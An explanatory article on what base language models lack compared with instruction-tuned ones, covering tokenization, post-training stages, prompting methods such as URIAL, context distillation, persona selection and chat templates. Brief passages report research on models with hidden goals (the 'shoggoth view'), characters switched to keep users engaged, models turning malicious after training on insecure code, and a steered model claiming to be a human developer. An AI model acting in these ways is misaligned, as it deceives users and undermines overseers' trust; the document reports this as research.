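# What a Base Language Model Lacks Compared with an Instruction-Tuned Model

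## How a language model continues text and how it is tuned to answer

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers make one in two phases. During pretraining, they train the network on a very large collection of documents, solely to predict how each document continues, which produces a base model. During post-training, they train the same network further to reply to requests as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on instruction-tuned models. A base model has much the same knowledge of facts and languages as an instruction-tuned model, but it does not reliably reply to requests. Given a question, it may answer it, repeat it, or write more questions, and it may continue until something outside the model stops it.

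### Tokens and probabilities

The network works on tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or parts of words. *Tokenization and Basic Prompting*, a set of Northeastern University course notes that uses the small base model Qwen3-0.6B-Base, shows "Shakespeare was a" split into four tokens: "Sh", "akespeare", " was" and " a" (leading spaces included). The network receives only the tokens' index numbers.

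The usual way to choose a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly turns the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) works through the string abcababc. Replacing ab with d gives dcddc, and replacing dc with e gives ede, which shortens the string from eight symbols to three and expands the vocabulary from three entries to five. Real vocabularies are far larger. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 50,257 entries, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base has 151,936. A handful of entries mark structure, such as the end of a document, rather than ordinary text.

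For a given sequence of tokens the network outputs one score per vocabulary entry, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution,

p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is the probability of each possible token x_t given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. That is how Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, set up the problem:

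p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}).

Pretraining adjusts the network so that real documents become more probable. In practice, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, which is a sum with one term per token. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which training raises the probability of "jumps" because that word came next in the text. Training favours truth and usefulness only as far as they help the model predict the documents.

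### The program around the model

To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the sequence, runs the network on the longer sequence, and repeats. In an example from Northeastern University's notes, always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) extends "Shakespeare was a" with " great" and then " writer", but within fifty tokens the text keeps repeating that he used his acting skills to enhance his writing. Picking tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, usually prevents this repetition and allows one prompt to have many continuations. Ten samples from "When you go to Boston, be sure to visit the" included the Museum of Fine Arts, the Massachusetts State House, the World Trade Center and Pentagon, and a 4th of July celebration followed a sentence later by the beginning of a quiz question. A claim about what a base model does with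 a prompt is therefore a claim about how often it produces different continuations, and a single output is weak evidence for it.

The model supplies only probabilities. The program writes the prompt, sets the sampling rule and controls when generation stops. It usually stops when the sampled token is a reserved end token, when the text reaches a length limit, or when a stop string, a piece of text chosen by the programmer, appears. Of these, only the reserved token depends on what the model has learned about endings. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat ending as one more outcome in the next-token distribution. They prove that this is equivalent to choosing at each position whether to stop and, if not, choosing a token.

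A stop string can make a model seem better behaved without changing the model itself. In an example from the Northeastern notes, a base model prompted with the opening of a Python function called "factorial" writes a correct function and then an entire unrequested main program. The notes' solution is to keep only the text before the first blank line, which leaves just the finished function.

### One question, two models

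In the standard example, given by Verma (2026) in *What Broke & Why*, a book on post-training, a base model that receives only the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may reply "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?", since quiz questions in the training data tend to come one after another. That reply is invented, but logged outputs come close to it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced an early family of instruction-tuned models, InstructGPT, compared them with GPT-3, the model they started from. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 in OpenAI's sample listed four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, which would be a good continuation if the prompt were a line in a worksheet.

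A multiple-choice test also begins with a question. In *Beginner question*, a thread on the forum of the software company Hugging Face, a user put "What is the capital of Germany?" to Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model from Meta. The output was a test with the options Columbus (Georgia), Atlanta, New York and Denver, and A was given as the correct answer. The user objected that the model should surely know the capital. Perhaps it did, since Patel uses "The capital of Germany is" as an example of a sentence that a pretrained model completes correctly. With so small a model, it is hard to tell whether it lacked the fact or would have produced it in a different format. The user also wondered why the reply always began with the question. This happened because the program printed the prompt before the continuation.

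Models also produce real repetition. Given "Tell me what job this famous person had" and then "Shakespeare:", Northeastern's base model wrote "I am a famous person" over and over until it reached the length limit. Web pages often show a question in the title and again at the top of the post, and once a text has repeated a sentence, another repetition becomes more probable. When the request was reworded as "Shakespeare worked as a", the same model wrote "playwright, actor".

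A forum page is another natural home for a bare question. *Base Model vs. Instruction-Tuned Model*, a teaching notebook, gave the base model Qwen2.5-0.5B the question "What should I do on my upcoming trip to Paris?". The continuation began like another poster's reply, wanting to know where and when the traveller planned to go. It drifted into a fresh request for tips, apologised for being an AI language model, and started a numbered list that the program cut off in mid-sentence at 150 tokens. (The apology suggests that chatbot text had found its way into the pretraining data.)

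Sometimes a base model does answer the question. Schoolbooks and lists of frequently asked questions put the answer straight after the question, so "Paris" is as legitimate a continuation as the others. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building these models, points out that a prompt ending in "Answer:" resembles a common pattern that "Paris" would complete. But the model may keep writing after it answers. In *A large amount of irrelevant information is generated*, kennethxian (2023) complained that when asked what 1+1 equals, Yi, another base model, gave 2 along with a lot of unrelated text. A contributor to the project explained that the first public releases were only base models.

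These are anecdotes, mostly from very small models, but some counts exist. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines 2,000 responses by Olmo-3-7B to mathematics problems. When a response opened with a single newline, the next word was most often "Answer" (29%), which starts an answer, or "Problem" (24%), which is the heading of a problem. Accuracy was 14% after "Answer" and 1% after "Problem".

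Base models also vary more than the definition suggests in how often they answer a question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models on 500 mathematics questions, with no text added around the question, and used another model to judge whether each output was an answer or just more text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, probably because their pretraining data contained question-answer pairs. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the paper calls it a nearly pure base model.

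The tuned model receives the France question inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks it as a user's message and shows that the assistant's message comes next. A typical output, invented for illustration, is "The capital of France is Paris." followed by the reserved token for the end of a turn, at which the program halts. In the Paris notebook's logged output, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct generated recommendations for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and Montmartre, followed by a wish that the traveller have fun. The comparison slightly favours the tuned model because its prompt also included an instruction to help travellers and an opening exchange of greetings, while the base model received only the question.

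### The stages of post-training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests together with the answers they want, and continue next-token training on those examples. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, describe the intended lesson: the request is "an instruction to be followed, not a pattern to be continued". A request for a tiramisu recipe should not lead to a request for a cake recipe. Their loss for one example is

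−log p(response | instruction),

which is the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the tokens of the response. This is the pretraining loss with the instruction's terms left out. Radford and colleagues had already remarked in 2019 that a supervised objective is the ordinary one, evaluated on only part of the sequence.

The rule that leaves those terms out is the loss mask. It gives each token of the training example a 1 if the model is to learn to predict it and a 0 if not. With invented probabilities, the France example looks like this:

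| Token | Mask | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token of the question | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| "." | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| End-of-turn token | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The loss is −log(0.02 × 0.50 × 0.05), about 7.6, before tuning and about 0.2 afterwards. Every probability in the response depends on the question, but this loss does not train the model to write questions. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) notes that the loss may cover both the instruction and the response or the response alone, and Hewitt and colleagues cite work in which covering both gave better results. A developer who masks out the end-of-turn token, shown in the last row of the table, gives the model no direct training in when to stop.

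Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between two or more answers to the same request, with a judgement of which is better. It can teach things that a single example answer shows poorly, such as how long a reply should be. OpenAI used one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It had people rank outputs, trained a separate network (the reward model) to predict the rankings, and then adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimisation does not need a separate reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes it as directly raising the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the less-preferred one.

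In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from a program that checks a sum or runs a software test, or from a reward model, which is why human feedback belongs to this stage as much as to preference tuning. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same question and credits each with its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one of eight answers is right, it gets a large positive credit, but if all eight score the same, none gets any credit and the model learns nothing from them. Verma explains that the stages usually come in the order they do because a model that cannot yet produce a well-formed attempt scores zero every time and has nothing to learn from. The order is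 not compulsory, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that Liu and colleagues set out to understand, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

This tuning can take far less compute and data than pretraining. OpenAI put the InstructGPT procedure at less than 2% of what pretraining used, and suggested that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. People who compared outputs preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Since the smaller model can't have known more, people probably preferred its outputs because they replied to the request instead of continuing it, even though GPT-3 was a far more capable network.

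### Four behaviours, and two senses of "lacks"

Four behaviours make up most of the practical difference between base and instruction-tuned models, and a test of each must separate what the model does from what the surrounding program does. A model takes turns if, given a conversation, it writes one message and doesn't go on to write the other party's reply. The base model in the Paris notebook failed at this within two sentences. A model keeps to its role if it continues to write as the assistant and treats each message according to its label, so that a user's instruction has a different effect from the same words in a retrieved web page. A model stops at the end of an answer if it gives an end token high probability once the answer is complete, without relying on a stop string or length limit. A model refuses if it declines certain requests, mainly harmful ones, across different wordings,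 and still answers harmless requests that resemble them.

Saying that a base model lacks one of these behaviours may mean that the behaviour is absent, so that no reasonable prompt brings it out, or that it is unreliable, appearing only in some samples or only when the prompt resembles the right sort of document. For plain question-answering, the evidence above already favours "unreliable". Refusal may be similar, since *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that several base models turn down some harmful requests before any tuning as assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) go further in *The Persona Selection Model*, arguing that post-training mostly selects and refines an assistant character that the pretrained network can already write, though they are unsure how complete this account is. The answer may differ among the four behaviours. An easy first test is to change only the prompt and leave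 the network's weights alone.

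## An assistant made by prompting a base model

One way to get an assistant from a base model is to give it the beginning of a conversation with an assistant and let it continue. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They put fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question. Two members of the team had written the conversations without much planning, before any of the tests existed. The assistant is polite, helpful and accurate in all fourteen.

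### Fourteen conversations and a question

Every message in the prompt begins with the label "Human:" or "Assistant:". The program adds the user's question under a new "Human:" label, writes "Assistant:" after it, and lets the model continue. Every earlier question in the transcript is followed by a helpful reply, so the most likely continuation is another helpful reply. The prompt changes only what the next-token distribution is conditioned on, so p(reply | question) becomes p(reply | fourteen conversations, question).

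The program also used the labels to find the end of a reply. After a reply, the model would go on to write the next "Human:" turn, so the program used that string as its stop string. Turn-taking therefore depended on the model, the program and the prompt. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their human comparisons because such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop string. A prompt with a single sample conversation worked nearly as well as the full prompt. Crowdworkers who compared replies from the 52-billion-parameter model preferred the one-conversation version 47% of the time.

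The prompt affected more than the format. The team wrote about two hundred test items, each with a better and a worse response, and measured how often a model rated the better one higher. The prompt raised this accuracy, especially in large models. Accuracy rose even on the items about harm, although the assistant never refuses anything in the prompt's fourteen conversations. Small models handled the long prompt poorly and wrote worse Python functions with it than without it, while the two largest models wrote better ones.

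This experiment is unusually good evidence because Anthropic's 2021 models predate ChatGPT, so they could not have trained on its output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule out that recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, trained on the output of other language models. It compares an older model, OpenAI's davinci-002, to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of contamination from fallout. The pretraining data for Anthropic's models did include film scripts and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, so the models could learn what a labelled conversation looks like without seeing a modern chatbot.

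Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. A prompted model imitates what a helpful and seemingly honest person would write, and such a person might well offer to book a flight, which the model can't do. Nothing in the prompt makes the model's replies match its abilities.

### Training the prompt into the weights

The fourteen conversations in the prompt also took up most of the 8,192 tokens these models could take in at a time, leaving only about 1,500. Fine-tuning on the conversations would free that space, but training on a text has a different effect from putting it in the prompt. If a prompt counts from 1 to 63, the model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. Fine-tuning on the same sequence instead teaches the model that documents tend to look like that one, so it doesn't give a high probability to 64 as the start of a new document.

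The team's solution, context distillation, trains the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. At a single position it is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of p₀ · log(p₀ / p_θ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompted model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 after "Assistant:" and everything else 0.4, while the unprompted copy gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75, and it falls to zero as the copy's probabilities approach 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary fine-tuning would supply one correct token here. Distillation supplies the whole distribution, including how uncertain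 the prompted model was.

The team ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over a mixture of pretraining text and questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with the label "Assistant:" before each answer. At every position, they stored the probabilities of its fifty most likely tokens, grouped the rest into a fifty-first category, and trained models of all sizes to match. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many but not all of the tests. Crowdworkers preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse. Training could therefore build most of the effect of the fourteen conversations into the weights without people writing or ranking more answers.

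### URIAL: three examples in a fixed style

Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, managed with a much shorter prompt. Their paper, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, begins by listing what untuned models do wrong when they receive a request. The models may repeat the question, make up more questions, give background on it instead of answering, or answer in a way people don't like, for instance incoherently.

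The URIAL method puts a system prompt and three fixed examples before the user's request. The system prompt describes the conversation and how the assistant should behave, and is adapted from the one for Llama-2-chat, Meta's tuned model. In one example, the user asks about renewable energy. In another, the assistant plays a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the third, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem, and suggests better ways to deal with the theft. Like ChatGPT's answers, the example answers open by engaging with the question in a friendly way, use a numbered list where the subject allows one, and end with a short summary. The system prompt and examples total 1,011 tokens.

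To test URIAL, the team assembled 1,000 instructions from existing collections. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 harmful or provocative instructions. The base model Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with only a template marking where the question ended and the answer began. Plain examples raised the average to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Llama-2-7B-chat. With URIAL, the larger Llama-2-70B outscored its tuned version by 4.74 to 4.67, and Mistral-7B outscored its tuned version by 4.63 to 4.44.

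Those last two margins are small, and the comparison favours URIAL because Lin and colleagues wrote their examples in the style of OpenAI's chat models, which also did the scoring. People who compared pairs of answers agreed with the automatic judgements 87.8% of the time, so the scores aren't only a product of the scoring models' biases. URIAL also raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, but this result needs care because, unlike Anthropic's fourteen conversations, URIAL's prompt includes rules about harmful requests and an example of how to handle one. The team didn't recommend prompting as a general replacement for tuning, which they thought might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act in several steps.

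### Where tuned and base models choose different tokens

The idea for URIAL came from a measurement of how much tuning changes a model's choices. Lin and colleagues gave a question to a tuned model and recorded its answer, always taking the most probable token. They then went through the answer one position at a time. At each position the base model received the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and the team looked up where the tuned model's next token stood in the base model's ranking. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. For the question about the capital of France, with invented ranks, the result might look like this:

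| Tokens in the tuned model's answer | Rank in the base model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 25 | shifted |
| " question", "!" | 1 each | unshifted |
| " The" | 2 | marginal |
| " capital", " of", " France", " is", " Paris", "." | 1 each | unshifted |

Eight of the ten tokens are the base model's first choice, and nine are in its top three. In the real comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version, over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were in its top three. Two other pairs of models also had few shifted positions.

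The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts of an answer were usually unshifted. In one example, about dog breeds, the base model's first choices included the key answer, "Chihuahua", and details of the breed's weight and length. The two models differed most near the beginning of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five.

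It makes sense for the differences to gather there, because many kinds of document could follow a bare question, and the first few words of a reply rule most of them out. Lin and colleagues found that the base model could write a fluent answer by itself once the text contained "Thank you for asking! The". But the 77.7% measures only how well the base model continues an answer that is already under way, since at every position it had the tuned model's own words to build on. A base model that starts by writing another question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?", never reaches those later positions. Ranks also leave out probabilities. A token can be both models' first choice with a probability of 0.3 in one and 0.99 in the other, which is a large difference when the program samples at random. And even if few tokens change, the change inside the network that produces them need not be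 simple.

### Where prompting falls short of tuning

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, a test in which each request has a follow-up and a judge model scores both answers out of 10. Four of their nine comparisons are enough to see the pattern:

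| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, base with URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat instruction tuning on the first answer only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own test. It lost on the second answer in all nine cases, by four points with GPT-4.

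The likely reason is that every conversation in URIAL's prompt ends after one answer, so a model that continues the pattern has no example of a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, the second-answer score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its tuned version's 7.73. Fine-tuning didn't need two-turn examples. The team took one collection of single-turn question-answer pairs and either put them in the prompt or trained the base model on them. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave nearly the same first-answer scores with up to fifty pairs, but as the number of pairs grew, second answers got better with fine-tuning and worse with prompting. With 3 to 30 pairs, prompting gave Llama-3.1-8B better first answers than fine-tuning did, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 pairs to catch up. Beyond about thirty pairs, adding more to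 the prompt stopped helping.

The examples seem to work mainly by showing what an answer looks like. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 on first answers with URIAL's three examples and 6.94 with only the answers from those examples. With only the questions, it scored 5.90, lower than the 6.52 it got with no examples. Matching questions to the wrong answers reduced the score to 5.04, so the model does respond to how questions and answers fit together when it is given both. The system prompt's rules made no clear difference.

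The score of 6.52 without examples is surprisingly high. Zhao and colleagues traced it to the sampling settings that URIAL's developers had used, which belong to the program that runs the model. These settings always pick the most probable token and penalise repetition. The base model did much worse when sampling was highly random, whereas the tuned model did about equally well at every setting tested. Some of URIAL's apparent success therefore came from good sampling settings, and tuning helps partly by making the model less sensitive to them.

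Newer results are mixed. *RIDE* (2025), which chooses and restyles its examples more systematically, reports that base Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat its tuned version on three datasets, but URIAL had already done well with that model. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested Basque, a language with comparatively little training text. A base model averaged 2.98 without examples and 3.99 with URIAL, while the tuned model averaged 4.57, so the examples closed nearly two-thirds of the gap.

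On some tasks, base models have no deficit to make up. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models grade-school mathematics problems to reason through without examples. The base models did better, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B, and the tuned models matched or passed them only when the prompt included worked examples. However, doing well on these problems doesn't show that a model can hold a conversation.

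The results also depend on the base model. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tried to bring out rhetorical behaviour by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a network's internal activity while it runs. The Gemma-2 base models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions, whatever the researchers did. The base version of Qwen-2.5-14B reached a combined score of 3.05, almost the same as its tuned version's 3.14. The paper attributes this to instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, an explanation similar to that of Liu and colleagues. A prompt that turns Qwen into an assistant may therefore be drawing on pretraining that was already close to instruction tuning.

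### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation of why a few pages of text can do so much. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches the network many characters, or personas, because predicting a speech, a novel or a forum thread requires predicting how particular people write. When the network meets a conversation with someone called "Assistant", it has in effect a probability distribution over who that might be: a helpful expert, a rude one, a manipulative one. The text so far counts as evidence. In symbols,

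p(persona | text) ∝ p(text | persona) · p(persona).

Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful character is three times as likely as an unhelpful one to have produced each of Anthropic's sample conversations. One conversation then multiplies the odds of a helpful character by 3, and fourteen multiply them by 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million. After that, there is little doubt left for further examples to remove, which would fit the levelling-off at around thirty examples. It would also explain the result on harm, because a character who is considerate in fourteen conversations will probably decline to help with a crime, whether or not any of those conversations includes such a request.

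On this account, post-training works in a similar way, but its effect lasts. Each training example, a request x with a response y, makes characters who would respond to x with y more probable. This fits some odd experimental results. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, such as by claiming that the United States had 38 states. The training examples never mentioned states, but someone who uses those names probably lived at that time. The account also allows post-training to teach new skills. No character in the pretraining data knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools, so post-training must teach it. Marks and colleagues describe this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the syntax.

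In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activity when it answers as itself minus its average activity across the roles. It is close to the main direction along which the roles differ, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other.

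The team then took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Since a base model doesn't reliably answer questions about itself, they had it complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer that mentioned a religious purpose, and the speakers more often called themselves friendly or kind. Anthropic adds that axes extracted from the base models themselves looked very similar. So the base models could already represent a helpful human professional, and the Assistant developed from that character. Lu and colleagues think the association with being an AI came later, in post-training. The experiment doesn't show that a base model would produce this character without steering.

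Tuned models don't always stay at the Assistant end either. In simulated conversations of up to fifteen turns, they stayed there when asked for help with code or writing, but moved away during therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Steering had a stronger effect. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

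Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on how much of a tuned model's behaviour the chosen character explains. On the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the router view, which lies between these, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters, perhaps to keep users engaged, although no single character has that aim. Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles the question, and they expect much larger amounts of post-training to allow for more behaviour that no character explains.

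A reader of the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory explains results too easily after the fact. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, which the theory attributes to the kind of person who would write such code. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Marks replied that the code in that experiment looked deliberately harmful, and that the bird names could hardly have suggested the present day. The reader still disputed the first point but admitted that the bird names were harder to dismiss. Predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence than either example.

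Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that is some evidence against the idea that tuning only changes a character. They wrote a user message in which a coin toss decides between a dice problem (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails), and ended the text just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model, over many versions of this test, typically gave each outcome about 50%. The missing word was part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own turn.

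More often, though, a tuned model behaves much like a base model once the conversation format is gone. When the same team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, it treated the request as a line of text inside a programmer's notebook file. It closed the quotation marks and filled in the rest of the file's settings instead of writing a poem.

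## The chat template: how markers create turns

Claude Opus 4.6 filled in a file instead of writing a poem because its prompt had no conversation format. That format is the chat template, a fixed way of turning a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. Developers apply it to the training conversations, the program that runs the model later applies it to real ones, and turn-taking depends on both using the same boundaries.

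### From a list of messages to a sequence of tokens

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, such as user or assistant, and a text. In a discussion on Hugging Face, an outside contributor posted all the token ids for an invented conversation in the format of Qwen3-8B, a tuned model from Alibaba. The user writes "Hello assistant", the assistant answers "Hello user", the user asks "How are you?", and the assistant answers "I'm good".

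Qwen3-8B uses a format called ChatML. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, each turn starts with a reserved token, followed by the role name, a line break and the message, and ends with a second reserved token. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a longer header. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the role name sits between two reserved tokens, followed by a blank line, the message and an end-of-turn token. Another reserved token marks the beginning of the whole text.

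The table shows the conversation in both formats. For Llama 3, it lists ids only for the markers, role names and blank lines. The last column is the loss mask the contributor proposed for Qwen3.

| Part of the sequence | Qwen3 (ChatML) | Llama 3 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the text | none | 128000 | 0 |
| User header | 151644, 872, 198 | 128006, 882, 128007, 271 | 0 |
| "Hello assistant" | 9707, 17847 | message text | 0 |
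| End of turn | 151645, 198 | 128009 | 0 |
| Assistant header | 151644, 77091, 198 | 128006, 78191, 128007, 271 | 0 |
| "Hello user" | 9707, 1196 | message text | 1 |
| End of turn | 151645, 198 | 128009 | 1 |
| User header | 151644, 872, 198 | 128006, 882, 128007, 271 | 0 |
| "How are you?" | 4340, 525, 498, 30 | message text | 0 |
| End of turn | 151645, 198 | 128009 | 0 |
| Assistant header | 151644, 77091, 198 | 128006, 78191, 128007, 271 | 0 |
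| Empty reasoning block | 151667, 271, 151668, 271 | none | 1 |
| "I'm good" | 40, 2776, 1661 | message text | 1 |
| End of turn | 151645, 198 | 128009 | 1 |

Only 11 of the 35 tokens in Qwen3's formatted conversation belong to the messages. Token 151644 opens a turn, 151645 closes it, and 198 is a line break. The role names are ordinary tokens. Token 77091 is "assistant" without a space before it, and 17847, which appears in the user's greeting, is the same word with a space.

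When the user sends the first message, the program runs the template, which is usually a short script. *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, reproduces the script for Llama 3.1. The script loops over the list of messages, writes the markers around each one and, if the program sets that option, adds an assistant header at the end. The tokenizer then converts the text to ids. In Qwen3's format, this gives a ten-token prompt that ends with the first assistant header. The model then generates "Hello", " user" and the end-of-turn token. The program recognises that token's id, 151645, stops generation, and shows the user only the two words.

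When the user asks "How are you?", the program adds the question to its list and runs the template on the whole list again. The model now receives 26 tokens, ending in a new assistant header. These tokens are its only record of the conversation, and it generates the second reply from them.

This also means the model's earlier turns may differ from what it generated. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before an answer, between two dedicated markers (151667 and 151668). The template normally keeps the reasoning only in the latest round, so the table has a reasoning block in the second reply but not the first. Tool use is an exception, because a model that calls several tools in a row may still need its earlier reasoning. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how the script searches backwards for the last genuine user message to decide which reasoning to keep.

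The network receives the whole conversation, including the markers, as a single text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models continue a sequence of tokens just as base models do. The person who started the forum thread worried that if an end token follows every message, the model will learn that text can continue after the end. It will, and that is correct, because another turn often does follow in the training conversations. The end-of-turn token ends generation only because the program stops when it appears. Llama 3 has a separate end-of-text token for the end of a document. Later in the thread, the same person guessed that Meta kept the two tokens separate so that tuning would not overwrite what the base model had learned about documents.

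### When the assistant header is missing

The assistant header is only a few tokens long, but it determines whose turn comes next. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

An engineer ran into this when using vLLM, a program for running models on servers, with Kimi K2, a tuned model from Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of 4,000 requests, many of which should have led the model to call a tool, meaning to write a request for another program to run. The model made almost 1,300 successful calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM. The template could add the assistant header, but vLLM didn't pass on the setting that turns it on, so each prompt ended right after the user's message. The model then continued in plain text instead of beginning a proper reply.

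To find the fault, the engineer ran the template separately and sent vLLM the finished text, and most of the failures disappeared. A second formatting fault occurred when an earlier message was empty. vLLM stored the message as a small data structure, and the template printed that structure's code into the conversation. After the Kimi team corrected the template, successful calls rose to about a thousand. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the first result reflected the program's mistakes more than the model's ability.

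### Reserved tokens and their vectors

A network uses a token's id to look up a row in a table of learned vectors, called embeddings, and calculates with that row rather than with the id itself. A reserved token has one id, so it has its own row.

Llama 2 had reserved tokens for the beginning and end of a text, but the tags around a user's message were ordinary text. PyTorch's tutorial *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* runs the tokenizer on the opening tag and gets three tokens, which are a bracket, an abbreviation of "instruction" and another bracket. A base model has already learned something about all three from other documents. In Llama 3, each marker is a single reserved token.

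What a base model knows about a reserved token depends on whether the token occurred in pretraining. Write e_i for the row of token i and L for the loss on some text. If the token does not occur in the text, no prediction depends on its row, so

∂L/∂e_i = 0,

and this training step gives the row no new information. (Some models also use the table to score possible next tokens, and then every row changes a little at each step.) PyTorch describes the extra markers as untrained in the Llama 3 base model and recommends a different prompt for it. Meta's format for that model is just the beginning-of-text token followed by the text to continue.

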